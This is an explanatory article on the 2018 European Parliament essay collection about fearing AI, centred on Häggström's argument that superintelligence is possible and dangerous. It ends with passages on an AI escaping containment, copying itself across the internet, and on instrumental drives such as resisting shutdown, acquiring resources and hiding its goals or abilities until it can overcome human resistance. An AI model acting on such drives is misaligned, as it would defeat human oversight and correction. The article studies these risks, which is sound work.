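# Olle Häggström's and Miles Brundage's 2018 essays on advanced AI for the European Parliament

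## The 2017 meeting in Brussels and the 2018 collection

The European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018) collects four short essays on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may help or harm humanity. The essays grew out of a public debate at the Parliament in Brussels on 19 October 2017, and the four contributors disagree sharply. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, thought the great danger was imaginary. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, wanted the European Union to start writing rules at once. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, argued that machines far more intelligent than humans are possible and could be catastrophic unless people work out beforehand how to give them the right goals. Miles Brundage, who studied technology policy, argued that AI could enormously improve human life if people first solve certain technical and political problems.

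### STOA

The debate and the collection both came from STOA (Science and Technology Options Assessment). Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) regularly vote on matters involving science or technology, and STOA exists to give them evidence from people with no stake in the vote. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by a network of parliamentary bodies that assess technology, traces STOA to an October 1985 report in which the Parliament held that only an autonomous office could meet this need. STOA opened in March 1987 as an 18-month trial. In September 1988 the Parliament's Bureau made it permanent, on condition that it serve every standing committee.

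A panel of MEPs is politically responsible for the work. The Parliament enlarged the panel in 2015 to include 24 members from eight committees (Kuljanic and McCormack, 2016). By October 2024, it had four chairs and 23 other members (STOA, 2024). STOA is now called the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology but has kept its old initials.

Any committee or individual MEP may propose a study or an event. The panel can accept, alter or reject the proposal, or merge it with another. A small secretariat in the Parliament's research service then carries out the decision, usually by hiring universities, institutes or individual researchers. MEPs are the intended readers, but STOA also publishes its studies and streams its events for the public. Its subjects in those years included precision farming, quantum technology and the Ebola outbreak, and by 2016 it had published a study on the ethics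 of robotics.

It is hard to tell whether any of this changes a law, because legislation seldom cites the studies behind it, as EPTA concedes, and policymakers consult many sources at once. In early 2014, STOA surveyed the MEPs on its panel and a sample of parliamentary staff. They called STOA credible but said it needed to do more to reach members outside the panel.

### The meeting of 19 October 2017

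María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish MEP in the liberal ALDE group and a member of the STOA panel, requested the debate on AI. She explains why in the foreword to the collection, which the Parliament also published in Spanish as Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*. In February 2017 the Parliament had passed a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, the EU's executive, on civil law rules for robotics. She recalls that many members had to make sense of terms they were perhaps hearing for the first time, including smart autonomous robots and electronic personality, the idea that the law might one day treat a robot as a kind of person. She concluded that any future law in this field would need to draw on a dialogue with experts.

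She wanted the experts to discuss whether society can trust AI to benefit it, a much wider question than robots and civil law. STOA titled the event *Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* In the invitation, *Will artificial intelligence really improve our lives?* (2017), Philip Boucher, who worked in STOA's Scientific Foresight Unit, contrasted Elon Musk's warning of a threat to the human race with Bill Gates's expectation that AI will make people more productive and creative. He added that both men saw opportunities as well as challenges. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024), Häggström recalled that the prominence of the words "rational" and "optimistic" in the publicity had provoked him to examine what optimism means.

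*Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) is STOA's account of the meeting. Eva Kaili, the Greek MEP who then chaired STOA, welcomed the audience and said that the EU should lead in thinking about new technology, including its bad effects. Giménez Barbat chaired the meeting. The main speaker was Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and the author of *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, a book on the long decline of violence. He reviewed measurements of human wellbeing over time and concluded that humanity is making progress and has every reason to be optimistic about the future in general.

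The audience therefore heard a case for optimism about the world before anyone had made one about AI. The four panellists then discussed AI, each from a different discipline, and a debate with the audience followed. Metzinger declined to choose between optimism and pessimism and asked for rational risk management instead. In the debate, Pinker turned from general progress to AI and joined Bentley in dismissing the danger that Häggström had just described, though for different reasons.

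Four days after the meeting, Häggström (2017) wrote in the blog post *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* that the event had "turned out OK", all things considered, and that he had enjoyed debating with Pinker, Brundage and Metzinger. He deliberately left Bentley off that list, and complained in a footnote that Bentley had interrupted the others and taken as much of the microphone time as he could get. This is only one side of the story, told by an opponent of Bentley's. Häggström also regretted that the panel had no time to go deeper into the risk of an AI catastrophe. His essay in the collection reuses some of the blog post and gave him another chance to discuss that risk.

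### From the debate to the collection

After the meeting, the four panellists submitted written versions of their arguments. Boucher writes in his introduction, which PubAffairs Bruxelles carries in English, that STOA gave them "carte blanche" to make their case on their own terms and in their own style, and each did so. The collection consists of Giménez Barbat's foreword, Boucher's introduction and the four essays, with no joint conclusion. Pinker did not contribute an essay, but his endorsement appears at the top of Boucher's (2018) announcement, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*. He called the volume "superb" and its authors "real experts", although one of them spends a good part of his essay rebutting Pinker.

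The European Parliament dates the collection to 26 March 2018 and files it under "In-Depth Analysis", but describes the contents as "four opinion pieces". According to a disclaimer in the front matter, the pieces are background material for MEPs and parliamentary staff, the authors are solely responsible for the content, and their opinions do not necessarily match the Parliament's official position. It would therefore be a mistake to cite Häggström's essay or Brundage's as a finding or belief of the Parliament, which published four people with different views and left readers to weigh their arguments.

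### The four authors

Häggström was professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He did not build AI systems and came to the subject through reading. In 2024 he recalled that the text that had done most to convince him was a 2008 paper on AI and global risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early American writer on the safety of advanced AI. Oxford University Press published Häggström's book on science, technology and the future of humanity, *Here Be Dragons*, in 2016, and his essay refers readers to its fourth chapter for a fuller version of the argument. By the autumn of 2017 he was spending a good deal of time on the subject. In June he had submitted a keynote to a conference in Gothenburg, titled *Should apocalyptic AI scenarios be taken seriously?* (2017). In September he and his colleagues held a public workshop on threats to human survival as part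 of a programme for visiting researchers at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg.

Brundage was at an earlier stage of his career. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a podcast that interviewed him about his essay that January, introduces him as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who was also finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology. He had already written about how automation might affect work, education and leisure, a subject he returns to in the essay. He was also first author of a 2018 report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, so he was aware of the dangers. He wrote about benefits because, as he says in the opening paragraph of *Scaling Up Humanity* (the essay's English title), the risks had lately received a great deal of attention while there had been "little systematic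 discussion" of how exactly AI might do good in the long term.

Häggström and Brundage are closer in outlook than a pessimist and an optimist would be. Both draw on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Häggström writes that the arrival of superintelligent machines could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity, if people have prepared carefully enough. Brundage writes that nobody can say with confidence that humans will survive to enjoy a world of highly capable AI. He presents his essay as a close look at the benefits alone, and says outright that it is not a forecast. The two differ mainly in what they assume. Brundage supposes for the sake of discussion that people have solved the hard problems and asks what they would gain, while Häggström examines how hard one of those problems is.

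Bentley, of University College London, was the only computer scientist on the panel, and he complains that people who build AI are seldom heard in these debates. He separates fact from fiction about AI and classes the superintelligent machine that kills everyone as fiction. He supports this with three "laws" of AI, which he bases on the slow, specialised work of his own field. He cites Häggström's book as an example of belief in runaway AI.

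Metzinger taught philosophy at the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz. He fears that commercial and military competition will push AI research towards the countries with the weakest safety rules, so he wants the EU to draw up its own AI charter immediately while working towards a global one. He is the only one of the four to make machine suffering a central concern, and he wants the EU to ban research that risks creating conscious machines.

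### The AI of 2017 and the terms of the debate

The examples of AI progress available to Häggström and Brundage in 2017 are now dated. Within a few years, programs had gone from matching strong human players at the board game Go to beating all of them. Machines also outdid people on some image-processing tasks. Millions of people regularly used automatic translation, which Brundage chose to show how cheaply software spreads, since each small improvement can quickly reach many users. Speech recognition saved people typing but still fell short of human listeners in many settings. Google's driverless cars had covered almost 2.8 million kilometres in autonomous mode by June 2016, and the company was still testing them.

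Each of these systems did one kind of thing. Bentley stressed that no existing AI could use a single method to process speech, drive a car, wash the dishes and plan an investment strategy. Häggström granted that progress towards such breadth had been much less impressive than progress on single tasks, but he thought it unfair to call it zero. He gave the example of a program that had learned to play a series of Atari video games, where earlier programs would have mastered one.

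*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by this missing breadth, and means a machine with human-level or better ability across the range of tasks that people handle. Häggström's examples of such tasks include chess, basketball, writing software, cooking, caring for others and keeping up a conversation at dinner. *Superintelligence* means a machine that clearly exceeds humans across the whole range of abilities we call intelligence. A Go program that easily beats the world champion is still not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.

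An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People could survive and still lose those prospects, for example under a possibility Brundage mentions, a worldwide authoritarian state that uses automated surveillance and coercion to make itself all but impossible to overthrow. Mass unemployment and a new arms race, which Häggström also discusses, are grave dangers but not necessarily existential ones.

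*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers want. Making a system more capable does not by itself align it, since a system can be very good at reaching a goal that nobody meant to give it. Häggström uses the term alignment and avoids the older "friendly AI", which he thinks needlessly suggests a human personality. Brundage calls the same task the control problem.

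## Häggström's argument that superintelligence is possible and could come this century

Häggström approaches the danger from superintelligence by asking whether and when AI development will reach it, and what a superintelligent system would then be inclined to do. In Brussels, Bentley denied that such a system would ever exist, and Pinker denied that it would be dangerous. Häggström answers Bentley by arguing briefly that superintelligent programs are possible in principle, then discusses more cautiously whether and when anyone will find one.

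### The argument from physics and evolution

The argument for possibility takes up one paragraph of Häggström's essay in Bentley and colleagues. Laid out in steps, it goes as follows.

1. The human mind arises from physical matter, without a divine spark or any other kind of magic.
2. Evolution very probably did not come close to the most intelligent arrangement of matter when it arrived at the human brain.
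3. Superintelligent arrangements of matter are therefore possible.
4. A computer could simulate one of them.
5. Some computer program would therefore be superintelligent.

Häggström assumes that the mind is physical and does not defend this, so anyone who believes that a non-physical soul does the thinking can reject his argument at the outset.

Häggström's argument depends most on the claim about evolution. He gives no separate evidence for it, but it is easy to support. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and extra intelligence helps with that only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A bigger brain burns more energy, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres per second at best, far slower than signals in a computer chip. Evolution also works by small changes to existing animals and cannot start again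 with a better design. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species on Earth to build computers had also reached the limit of possible intelligence.

Häggström's argument needs humans to be far below the limit of possible intelligence, because a machine only slightly cleverer than the cleverest human would not clearly exceed humans across the whole range of abilities. This is harder to establish than that there is some room for improvement. Chess and Go programs beat every human player by a wide margin, which suggests that human brains are nowhere near the limit in those games, but nobody has comparable evidence about bringing up a child or running a government.

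Häggström relies on the Church–Turing thesis for the step from matter to software. In the 1930s, the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave an exact definition of what it means to compute something, and the two definitions proved equivalent. Turing's version uses an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. The thesis is that such a machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow step by step from definite instructions. An ordinary computer with enough memory and time can do the same. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step by step from definite instructions" is an informal idea, but nearly all mathematicians accept it.

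The thesis is about procedures, but a brain is a physical object, so Häggström's argument also requires that a step-by-step procedure can reproduce the physics of thinking accurately enough. Most scientists would grant this, although the physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can imitate.

A more practical difficulty is that the Church–Turing thesis does not cover speed, so a program that simulated a superintelligent object atom by atom might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Like many existence proofs in mathematics, Häggström's argument implies that a suitable program exists without showing how to find it. He says we do not know how hard it would be to find one.

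### The candidate routes

Häggström names several ways in which people might find the program, without predicting that any of them will succeed. Deep learning, which was booming in 2017, revives artificial neural networks, an old technique that had given disappointing results until faster machines and huge datasets became available. Genetic programming imitates biological evolution by making candidate programs compete and letting the successful ones reproduce with mutations. Both are "black box" methods, meaning that engineers can succeed with them without understanding how the resulting system reasons.

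In "Good Old-Fashioned AI", by contrast, programmers write the machine's concepts and rules of reasoning by hand. The last approach Häggström considers is imitating the human brain. Researchers might identify the high-level processes that matter for general intelligence and reproduce those. Or, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil has urged, they might copy a brain by brute force, down to the level of synapses or smaller, without first understanding it. Häggström accepts that all of these approaches may fail, but he thinks it reasonable to stay open to the possibility that one of them, or some combination, will eventually work.

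AI researchers were just as unsure about which approach would lead to human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 of them in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most, and allowed them to choose several. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. About 40% chose artificial neural networks, 29% evolutionary methods and 21% logic-based systems, the closest match to hand-coded AI. Overall, 29% chose copying a whole brain, but this included 46% of the people from a conference on artificial general intelligence and none of the highly cited researchers. Almost a third chose methods not yet discovered, and 18% thought that no method would ever contribute.

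### The two surveys that Häggström cites

On timing, Häggström draws on expert surveys, mainly Müller and Bostrom's. They invited 549 people from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted both conferences. Of the 170 people who replied, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline and 20 gave philosophy, according to the results on PT-AI, the philosophy conference's website.

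Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because people already associated it with particular groups and opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist, assuming that no major disruption halted science. They then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years.

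| Group | Replies | Median year for a 10% chance | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
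| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

Häggström reports a median estimate of 2050 for human-level AI and a median 50% chance of superintelligence within the following 30 years. He attributes these figures to the 100 most cited AI researchers, and they match that row of the table. He does not mention that only 29 of the 100 replied. But he chose the more cautious figures, since the results for all respondents would have made superintelligence look closer.

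They were probably the better ones to use. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises Müller and Bostrom's sample because its largest group, 72 people, came from the conference on artificial general intelligence. These people had chosen to work on general intelligence when most AI researchers were building specialised systems. They were also the most likely to reply, and their median is the same as the whole sample's.

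Two details of Häggström's summary could mislead a quick reader. He calls 2050 the median date for human-level artificial general intelligence, but Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human. Such a machine might still be unable to play basketball or hold a dinner conversation, which are among Häggström's own examples of general ability. His two figures also do not imply a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2080. If a respondent gave exactly the median answers, and thought superintelligence equally likely to follow whenever human-level AI arrived, the chance of human-level AI by 2050 and superintelligence within 30 years of its arrival would be half of a half, or 25%. The total chance by 2080 would be somewhat higher, because human-level AI might also arrive after 2050 and superintelligence soon after that.

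The averages leave out everyone who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for the 50% question, but 28 of the 170 did for the 90% question, meaning they thought the probability would never reach 90%.

The other survey is larger and more careful. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would be no more likely to respond than others. Grace and colleagues also used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom, under which high-level machine intelligence would arrive when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

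The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by about 2061). AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary by the research group that ran the survey, gives a median of 2057 for the wording closest to earlier surveys. Those surveys had produced medians between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts thinks the stricter definition explains part of the shift to later dates. Walsh's survey, which used an almost identical question, produced medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

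Although these results agree quite well, individual researchers did not. Those with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Small changes in wording also made a great difference. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of every task, and their 50% date was 122 years away. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a human can presumably do every job too, so the two dates should have been close together. The 77-year gap between them shows that the researchers did not have firm forecasts.

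This criticism does not undermine Häggström's use of the surveys, because he relies on how widely the estimates vary rather than on the 2050 date. He concludes that superintelligence may arrive in decades, in centuries or never, and that it would be reckless to hold a firm belief about which.

### An uncertain date may still be close

Häggström warns that people easily go from not knowing when superintelligence will arrive to assuming it is far off, and he credits this warning to a 2015 paper by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. Someone so uncertain that she thinks superintelligence equally likely to arrive in each of the next hundred years must give the coming decade a 10% chance, the same as any later decade in that century. To conclude that it is far off, she would need evidence against its arriving in the early decades.

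A week after the meeting, Häggström went further in a blog post about *Life 3.0*, a book on the future of AI by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark had written that virtually nobody expected superhuman AI within the next few years. Häggström said the same in public, but admitted that he had been "quietly wondering for some time" what the evidence was. He discussed an essay by Yudkowsky, who lists three reasons AI researchers commonly give for thinking general intelligence is decades away: they do not know how to build it with present technology, they know from their own work how hard it is to get even modest results, and they see every day how stupid their systems still are. Yudkowsky replies that all of this could be true five years before a breakthrough, or even one year before.

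Häggström finds this persuasive, and it does weaken the usual evidence, but the evidence keeps some value. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of researchers would say they had no idea how to build general intelligence if it were 30 years away, and 80% would say so if it were five years away. Hearing a researcher say this should then raise the odds of the later date by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is far too little to rule out the earlier one.

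### Bentley's three laws

Bentley was confident that superintelligence would never arrive. At the meeting he said, "It's entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge." He argued there from his own and other developers' experience that all progress takes hard work, each new algorithm solves one particular problem, and improvement soon slows down. In his essay in Bentley and colleagues, he turns this experience into his three laws.

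Bentley's first law is that challenges breed intelligence, an idea he takes from research on artificial life, in which scientists simulate evolving organisms. Intelligence appears and grows only where there are varied and unpredictable problems to overcome and success is rewarded. Most living things have managed without a brain. He argues that the system police use to read number plates, even if it could modify itself, would not become cleverer unless it faced a new and harder problem. He concludes that no AI will run out of control by improving itself, because it will become only as intelligent as people push it to be.

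The law may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. AI companies employ thousands of people to find harder problems for their systems. Machines can also provide the challenge themselves. Go programs have reached superhuman strength by playing against copies of themselves, so their opponents improved as fast as they did. Bentley has a good argument against the idea that a number-plate reader could suddenly become a genius on its own, but Häggström never suggested this. In the runaway scenario he describes, engineers are constantly trying to improve the system.

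Bentley's second law is that intelligence requires the right structure. He is replying to people who think that a machine with more artificial neurons than a human brain must be more intelligent than a human. He says that intelligence depends on how the neurons are organised, and that every kind of problem calls for a different organisation. He supports this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s.

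The theorem concerns searching. Suppose that there are finitely many places to look, and that each place holds one of finitely many values. Let A and B be two search methods that never look in the same place twice. The theorem then states that

Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where f is one way of filling all the places with values, m is the number of looks, d is the list of values found, and the sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all possible problems, therefore, no method is better than any other.

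For example, suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, which allows eight arrangements. A searcher opens two boxes and finds a 1 in both. Two arrangements are still possible, one with a 1 in the last box and one with a 0. If all eight were equally likely to begin with, the searcher has learned nothing about the last box, and a cleverer searcher could not predict its contents any better.

Bentley infers that no single structure suits all problems, and that researchers must keep inventing new ones. In the blog post *A spectacularly uneven AI report* (2018), published days after the collection came out, Häggström calls the theorem "an utter triviality". The theorem applies to a world without structure, where the contents of one box tell you nothing about the next. In the real world, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, and the beginning of a sentence limits how it can end, so a method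 that exploits such regularities can do well on a vast range of problems. Häggström had written a paper about the theorem ten years earlier, after the American creationist William Dembski used it to suggest that biological evolution was impossible.

Häggström's reply shows that the theorem does not rule out general intelligence, but Bentley's point about structure can stand without it. *Structuring Intelligence* cites Wolpert in explaining that vertebrates evolved brains with such different regions because a modular brain handles a variety of tasks more efficiently than any single way of representing them could. A general AI might likewise need many specialised parts. But human brains also have many specialised parts, and one person can still learn chess, cookery and Portuguese.

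Häggström's main reply to Bentley, in the essay and on his blog, is that we already know an algorithm with open-ended problem-solving ability exists, because the human brain runs one. To be sure that superintelligence will never emerge, Bentley must be sure that scientists will never discover anything comparable, however long they look. Häggström calls this dogmatic faith. Bentley argues in a footnote that people are not yet clever enough to create intelligence, since they do not understand how the brain works or why their own best methods succeed. This is a reason to expect slow progress, but it does not justify his certainty, because evolution produced the brain without understanding anything.

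Bentley also cites a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953. He takes it to mean that no algorithm can perfectly debug every other algorithm, so an AI that rewrote itself could never be sure the change worked in all cases without testing it. This is correct, but human programmers face the same limit and have been improving software for decades. A self-improving system could test its changes and keep the ones that seemed to help.

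### 100 features with ten values each

Bentley's third law is about testing. A small change to an intelligent system may destroy abilities it already had, so he thinks developers must test every new design on everything it is meant to do. His example is a system that sorts objects into two classes. If it recognises only ten colours, it can meet ten kinds of object. If it also distinguishes ten shades, it can meet 100 kinds. Each further feature multiplies the number by ten, so with 100 features there are 10^100 kinds. If the system drives a car and the two classes are "road" and "obstacle", its passengers would want to know that it sorts every kind correctly.

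Nobody could ever check, because a machine that tested a trillion objects per second would need 10^88 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Bentley concludes that the time needed for testing may grow exponentially with intelligence, and compares this to how accelerating gets harder as one approaches the speed of light.

Häggström replies that all engineers rely on partial testing. He asks Bentley to calculate how many cases Microsoft would have had to test before releasing the latest version of Word. With an alphabet of 26 letters, there are 26^100 possible lines of 100 letters, or about 3 × 10^141, which is already far more than the number in Bentley's example. Word works even though Microsoft did not test them all.

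Partial testing works because programs and the world both have structure. A word processor treats nearly all lines of text in the same way, so testing a few thousand of them reveals most of its faults. If a system passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations in which people will use it, its testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This holds whether there are 10,000 possible situations or 10^100. Bentley's own English wording, which Häggström quotes, requires tests only on "all likely permutations" of a problem, and nearly all of the 10^100 objects are combinations that no car will ever meet.

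Bentley is nevertheless right that testing can be a heavy burden. By the same rule, it takes about three billion tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a billion times. The tests must also resemble the situations in which the system will later be used, which is hard to guarantee if the system keeps learning or people use it in new ways. These problems are serious for driverless cars.

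These are problems of trust, however, and a system can be very capable before anyone has good reason to trust it. If thorough testing becomes impossible as intelligence grows, careless developers may go ahead even though careful ones will hold back. Bentley's third law, which he meant as reassurance, therefore gives Häggström another reason to worry.

### Systems and forecasts since 2018

Later progress in AI has weakened Bentley's claim that every new problem needs its own algorithm. By 2026, a single large language model could translate, write and correct software, interpret images, solve mathematical problems and discuss most subjects that people write about. Its developers train one neural network, first to predict text and then on more specific tasks, instead of writing a separate algorithm for each ability. Similar networks recognise speech, steer cars and control robots, but usually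 after separate training, so the tasks that Bentley said no single AI could do, from driving to washing dishes, are still more often split between several systems than done by one. Häggström's guess that general intelligence might come from gradually widening what a machine can do fits this history much better.

Data and computing power also turned out to matter more than Bentley allowed. He attacked the idea that faster computers would make AI exponentially cleverer, and Häggström objected that no serious thinker, not even Kurzweil, believed computing power alone would be enough. Both were right that it would not be, but much of the progress since then has come from using more data and computing power with designs that have changed comparatively little.

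In an analysis for policymakers, Carnegie Endowment (2023) argues that much of the urgency about superintelligence comes from extending a recent trend in which more data and computing power produced more impressive systems. It adds that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that leaders have to judge the question while media and investors reward hype. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicts a date by extrapolating the trend. It is a weaker objection to Häggström, who reached his conclusion in 2017, before the trend was so steep, from the possibility argument and from experts' disagreement.

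Experts' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50% date of 2060 from a survey in 2019. The researchers also questioned some of the people whom Grace and colleagues had surveyed in 2016. This group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to mean much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans is 2047, based on 1,714 answers collected in 2023. The date was 2060 in a survey one year earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, in November 2022.

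A shift of 13 years in one year makes it hard to believe that these dates are precise measurements. It does show that researchers had been surprised by how much AI could do. Some of their more specific forecasts were also too late. In 2016 they expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026, but teachers were already complaining about ChatGPT's essays at the start of 2023.

Company leaders predict much earlier dates than those in the surveys. According to Fortune, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade, and others in the industry expect it even sooner. These leaders know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they also need investors to believe in those systems. Häggström has no AI product to sell, and his own sense of urgency has grown. Häggström (2024) wrote that the breakthrough in AI now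 seemed nearer than ever. In a talk in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) ranked the handling of AI above climate change as the largest and most acute question facing humanity.

Some of the early dates in the surveys have now passed. The highly cited researchers surveyed by Müller and Bostrom gave a 10% chance that machines could do most professions by 2024, and Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by about 2025. No machine can yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. But an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so this is very weak evidence against the forecasters, and even weaker evidence for Bentley's certainty. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027.

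## Häggström's argument that a superintelligent system could be dangerous

Häggström thinks that if researchers ever built a superintelligent system, people would probably lose control of what happens to them. He compares their position to that of chimpanzees today, whose fate depends much more on human decisions than on their own. The outcome would then depend on what the system was trying to achieve, so this part of his essay in Bentley and colleagues is mostly about goals.

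Some safety researchers have studied keeping such a system in a "box", a computer that can affect the world only through a narrow channel watched by human guards. Häggström takes their general conclusion to be that people could contain a much cleverer being for a short while at best. Once out, it could move around the internet, leave backup copies of itself and get past any security it met. He spends only a few sentences on this step, and a sceptic may fairly ask for more. But owners have little reason to confine a useful system. Companies now routinely connect their AI systems to the internet, email and other software, because customers want systems that can do things for them.

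### The paperclip factory

Häggström illustrates the danger with a story that Bostrom published in 2003. An advanced AI runs a paperclip factory, and its programmers have told it to maximise production. Engineers keep improving it until, more or less by accident, they make it capable of improving itself. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it soon becomes the world's first superintelligent machine. Its goal is still to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the whole planet, including people, into a gigantic heap of paperclips, and then does the same to the solar system, the Milky Way and the rest of the observable universe.

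The paperclip example is a deliberate caricature, and Häggström says that as far as he knows, nobody is afraid of literal paperclips. He uses it to show that a catastrophe could happen without a mad scientist plotting revenge on humanity. The factory's owners wanted more paperclips, and the machine is not hostile to people. It uses their atoms because its goal gives it no reason not to.

A human manager with the same instructions would understand hundreds of unspoken limits. Giving a machine a modest target does not add those limits. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps building equipment to check.

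Häggström leaves open how fast a machine could improve itself. That depends on whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier or harder to get. As an illustration, let I be a system's ability, starting at 1, and suppose it grows at the rate

dI/dt = I^k

where k measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If k is 2, then I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. If k is 1, growth is exponential. If k is 1/2, then I = (1 + t/2)², which takes until time 18 to reach 100. Nobody knows the value of k for real AI research, or whether one number could describe it. Slow growth would give people more chances to notice a bad goal, though they might still be unable to correct it.

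### The Omohundro–Bostrom theory

Häggström admits that any prediction of what a superintelligent machine would do is partly speculation. He bases his own predictions on what he calls the Omohundro–Bostrom theory, after Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wrote about "basic AI drives" in 2008. He says the theory is less certain than a mathematical theorem and may need revising, but he finds it plausible enough to take its predictions seriously.

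The theory separates *final goals*, which a system pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help it reach its final goals. For someone saving for a trip to Lisbon, money is an instrumental goal, and they would stop saving if the trip were free.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as two orthogonal (perpendicular) axes along which possible minds can vary freely. Häggström allows for contrived exceptions in which the goal refers to the system itself. His example is the goal of keeping one's own general intelligence below that of an average dog in 2017, which no machine could achieve while being superintelligent.

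Häggström defines intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards particular goals, whatever they are. By this definition, a superintelligent machine could have the goal of maximising paperclips. He says newcomers often object that such a machine could not have so stupid a goal, and he replies that they are confusing intelligence with goals. In his view, the goal looks stupid to people because it conflicts with what they want.

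Pinker has made a more careful version of the objection. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces, he says that a system that pursued paperclips while "oblivious to every other goal" would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and give it power. But Häggström's machine understands that people would rather live, even though it doesn't care, and it would use that knowledge to predict how they will resist. Pinker's remark about what societies will build is more interesting because it is a prediction about engineers and companies. It assumes they can tell what a system cares about before they put it in charge of anything.

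The orthogonality thesis is in any case only about what is possible. It allows for a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but it also allows for a superintelligent machine devoted to human happiness, and it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. That depends on how people build the machine. Häggström therefore needs the other half of the theory, *instrumental convergence*, which is the claim that systems with very different final goals would adopt some of the same instrumental goals. He lists five:

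- surviving, which includes preventing people from switching it off
- acquiring hardware and other resources
- improving its own software and hardware
- preserving its final goal
- keeping a low profile if its final goal conflicts with human values, by hiding the goal or its abilities until it can easily overcome all human resistance.

Survival is the easiest to explain. A machine can do more towards almost any goal while it is running than after somebody turns it off or destroys it, so it has a reason to resist. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay sceptical of the argument, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies to the other four. Extra computers, for example, help with making paperclips, curing cancer and calculating digits of π.

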